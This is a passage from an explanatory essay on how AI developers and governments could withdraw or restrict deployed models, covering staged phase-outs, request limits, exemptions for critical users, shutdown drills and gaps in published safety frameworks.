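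Government buyers may want to prevent developers from withdrawing models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes draft federal purchasing rules that would require AI suppliers to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. A developer that had agreed to such terms might be unable to withdraw a model from the agencies using it, even after finding a serious fault.

Staged restriction would have helped OpenAI in August 2025. The company later said it had restored GPT-4o partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming. OpenAI now lets large customers turn on selected older models for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. If individual subscribers had had the same option from the first day, with a published end date, OpenAI might not have had to reverse its decision.

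A gradual phase-out is no use against an immediate danger, but a developer can also restrict how much people use a model. In one hypothetical incident in *Deployment corrections*, people use a model's agents to destabilise a small country, and the company reinstates an hourly request limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers. Such a limit suits harms that grow with volume, such as disinformation, but would do less against hackers, who may need to break in only once.

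Exemptions for critical users have a longer record. OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers, the Pentagon allowed for rare exceptions to its Claude ban, and the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 US organisations on 26 June. If the June order had exempted those organisations from the start, they would not have spent two weeks without their best tool for finding security flaws.

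Exempting some customers from a withdrawal also makes their accounts targets. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping a dangerous model running for approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Officials who choose the exempt users also gain influence over who gets the best technology. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that other leading developers have accepted a government right to approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

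Shutdown drills are the least developed of these ideas. A developer could announce that a model would be unavailable for an hour, switch it off and record what broke. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff to follow a written response plan. However, none of the withdrawals since 2023 is known to have followed a rehearsal with customers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models, and officials to verify that developers had obeyed an order, but it would not require developers to practice.

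Companies' own plans for withdrawal are also limited. Perez compared the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and found no provision for halting a model that is already running. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that lists rollback and, as a last resort, removal from the market, but criticises it for not specifying what would trigger either measure.

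Routine retirements give developers practice at removing a model, but usually after most customers have stopped using it. A drill that shut off a model for an hour would test how customers cope. If GitLab had rehearsed with any older model, it could have learned before June that its menu would keep offering a model that no longer worked. An hour would be long enough for a company to find such faults and discover where it was using a model without knowing it, but too short to learn how its staff would manage for a month.
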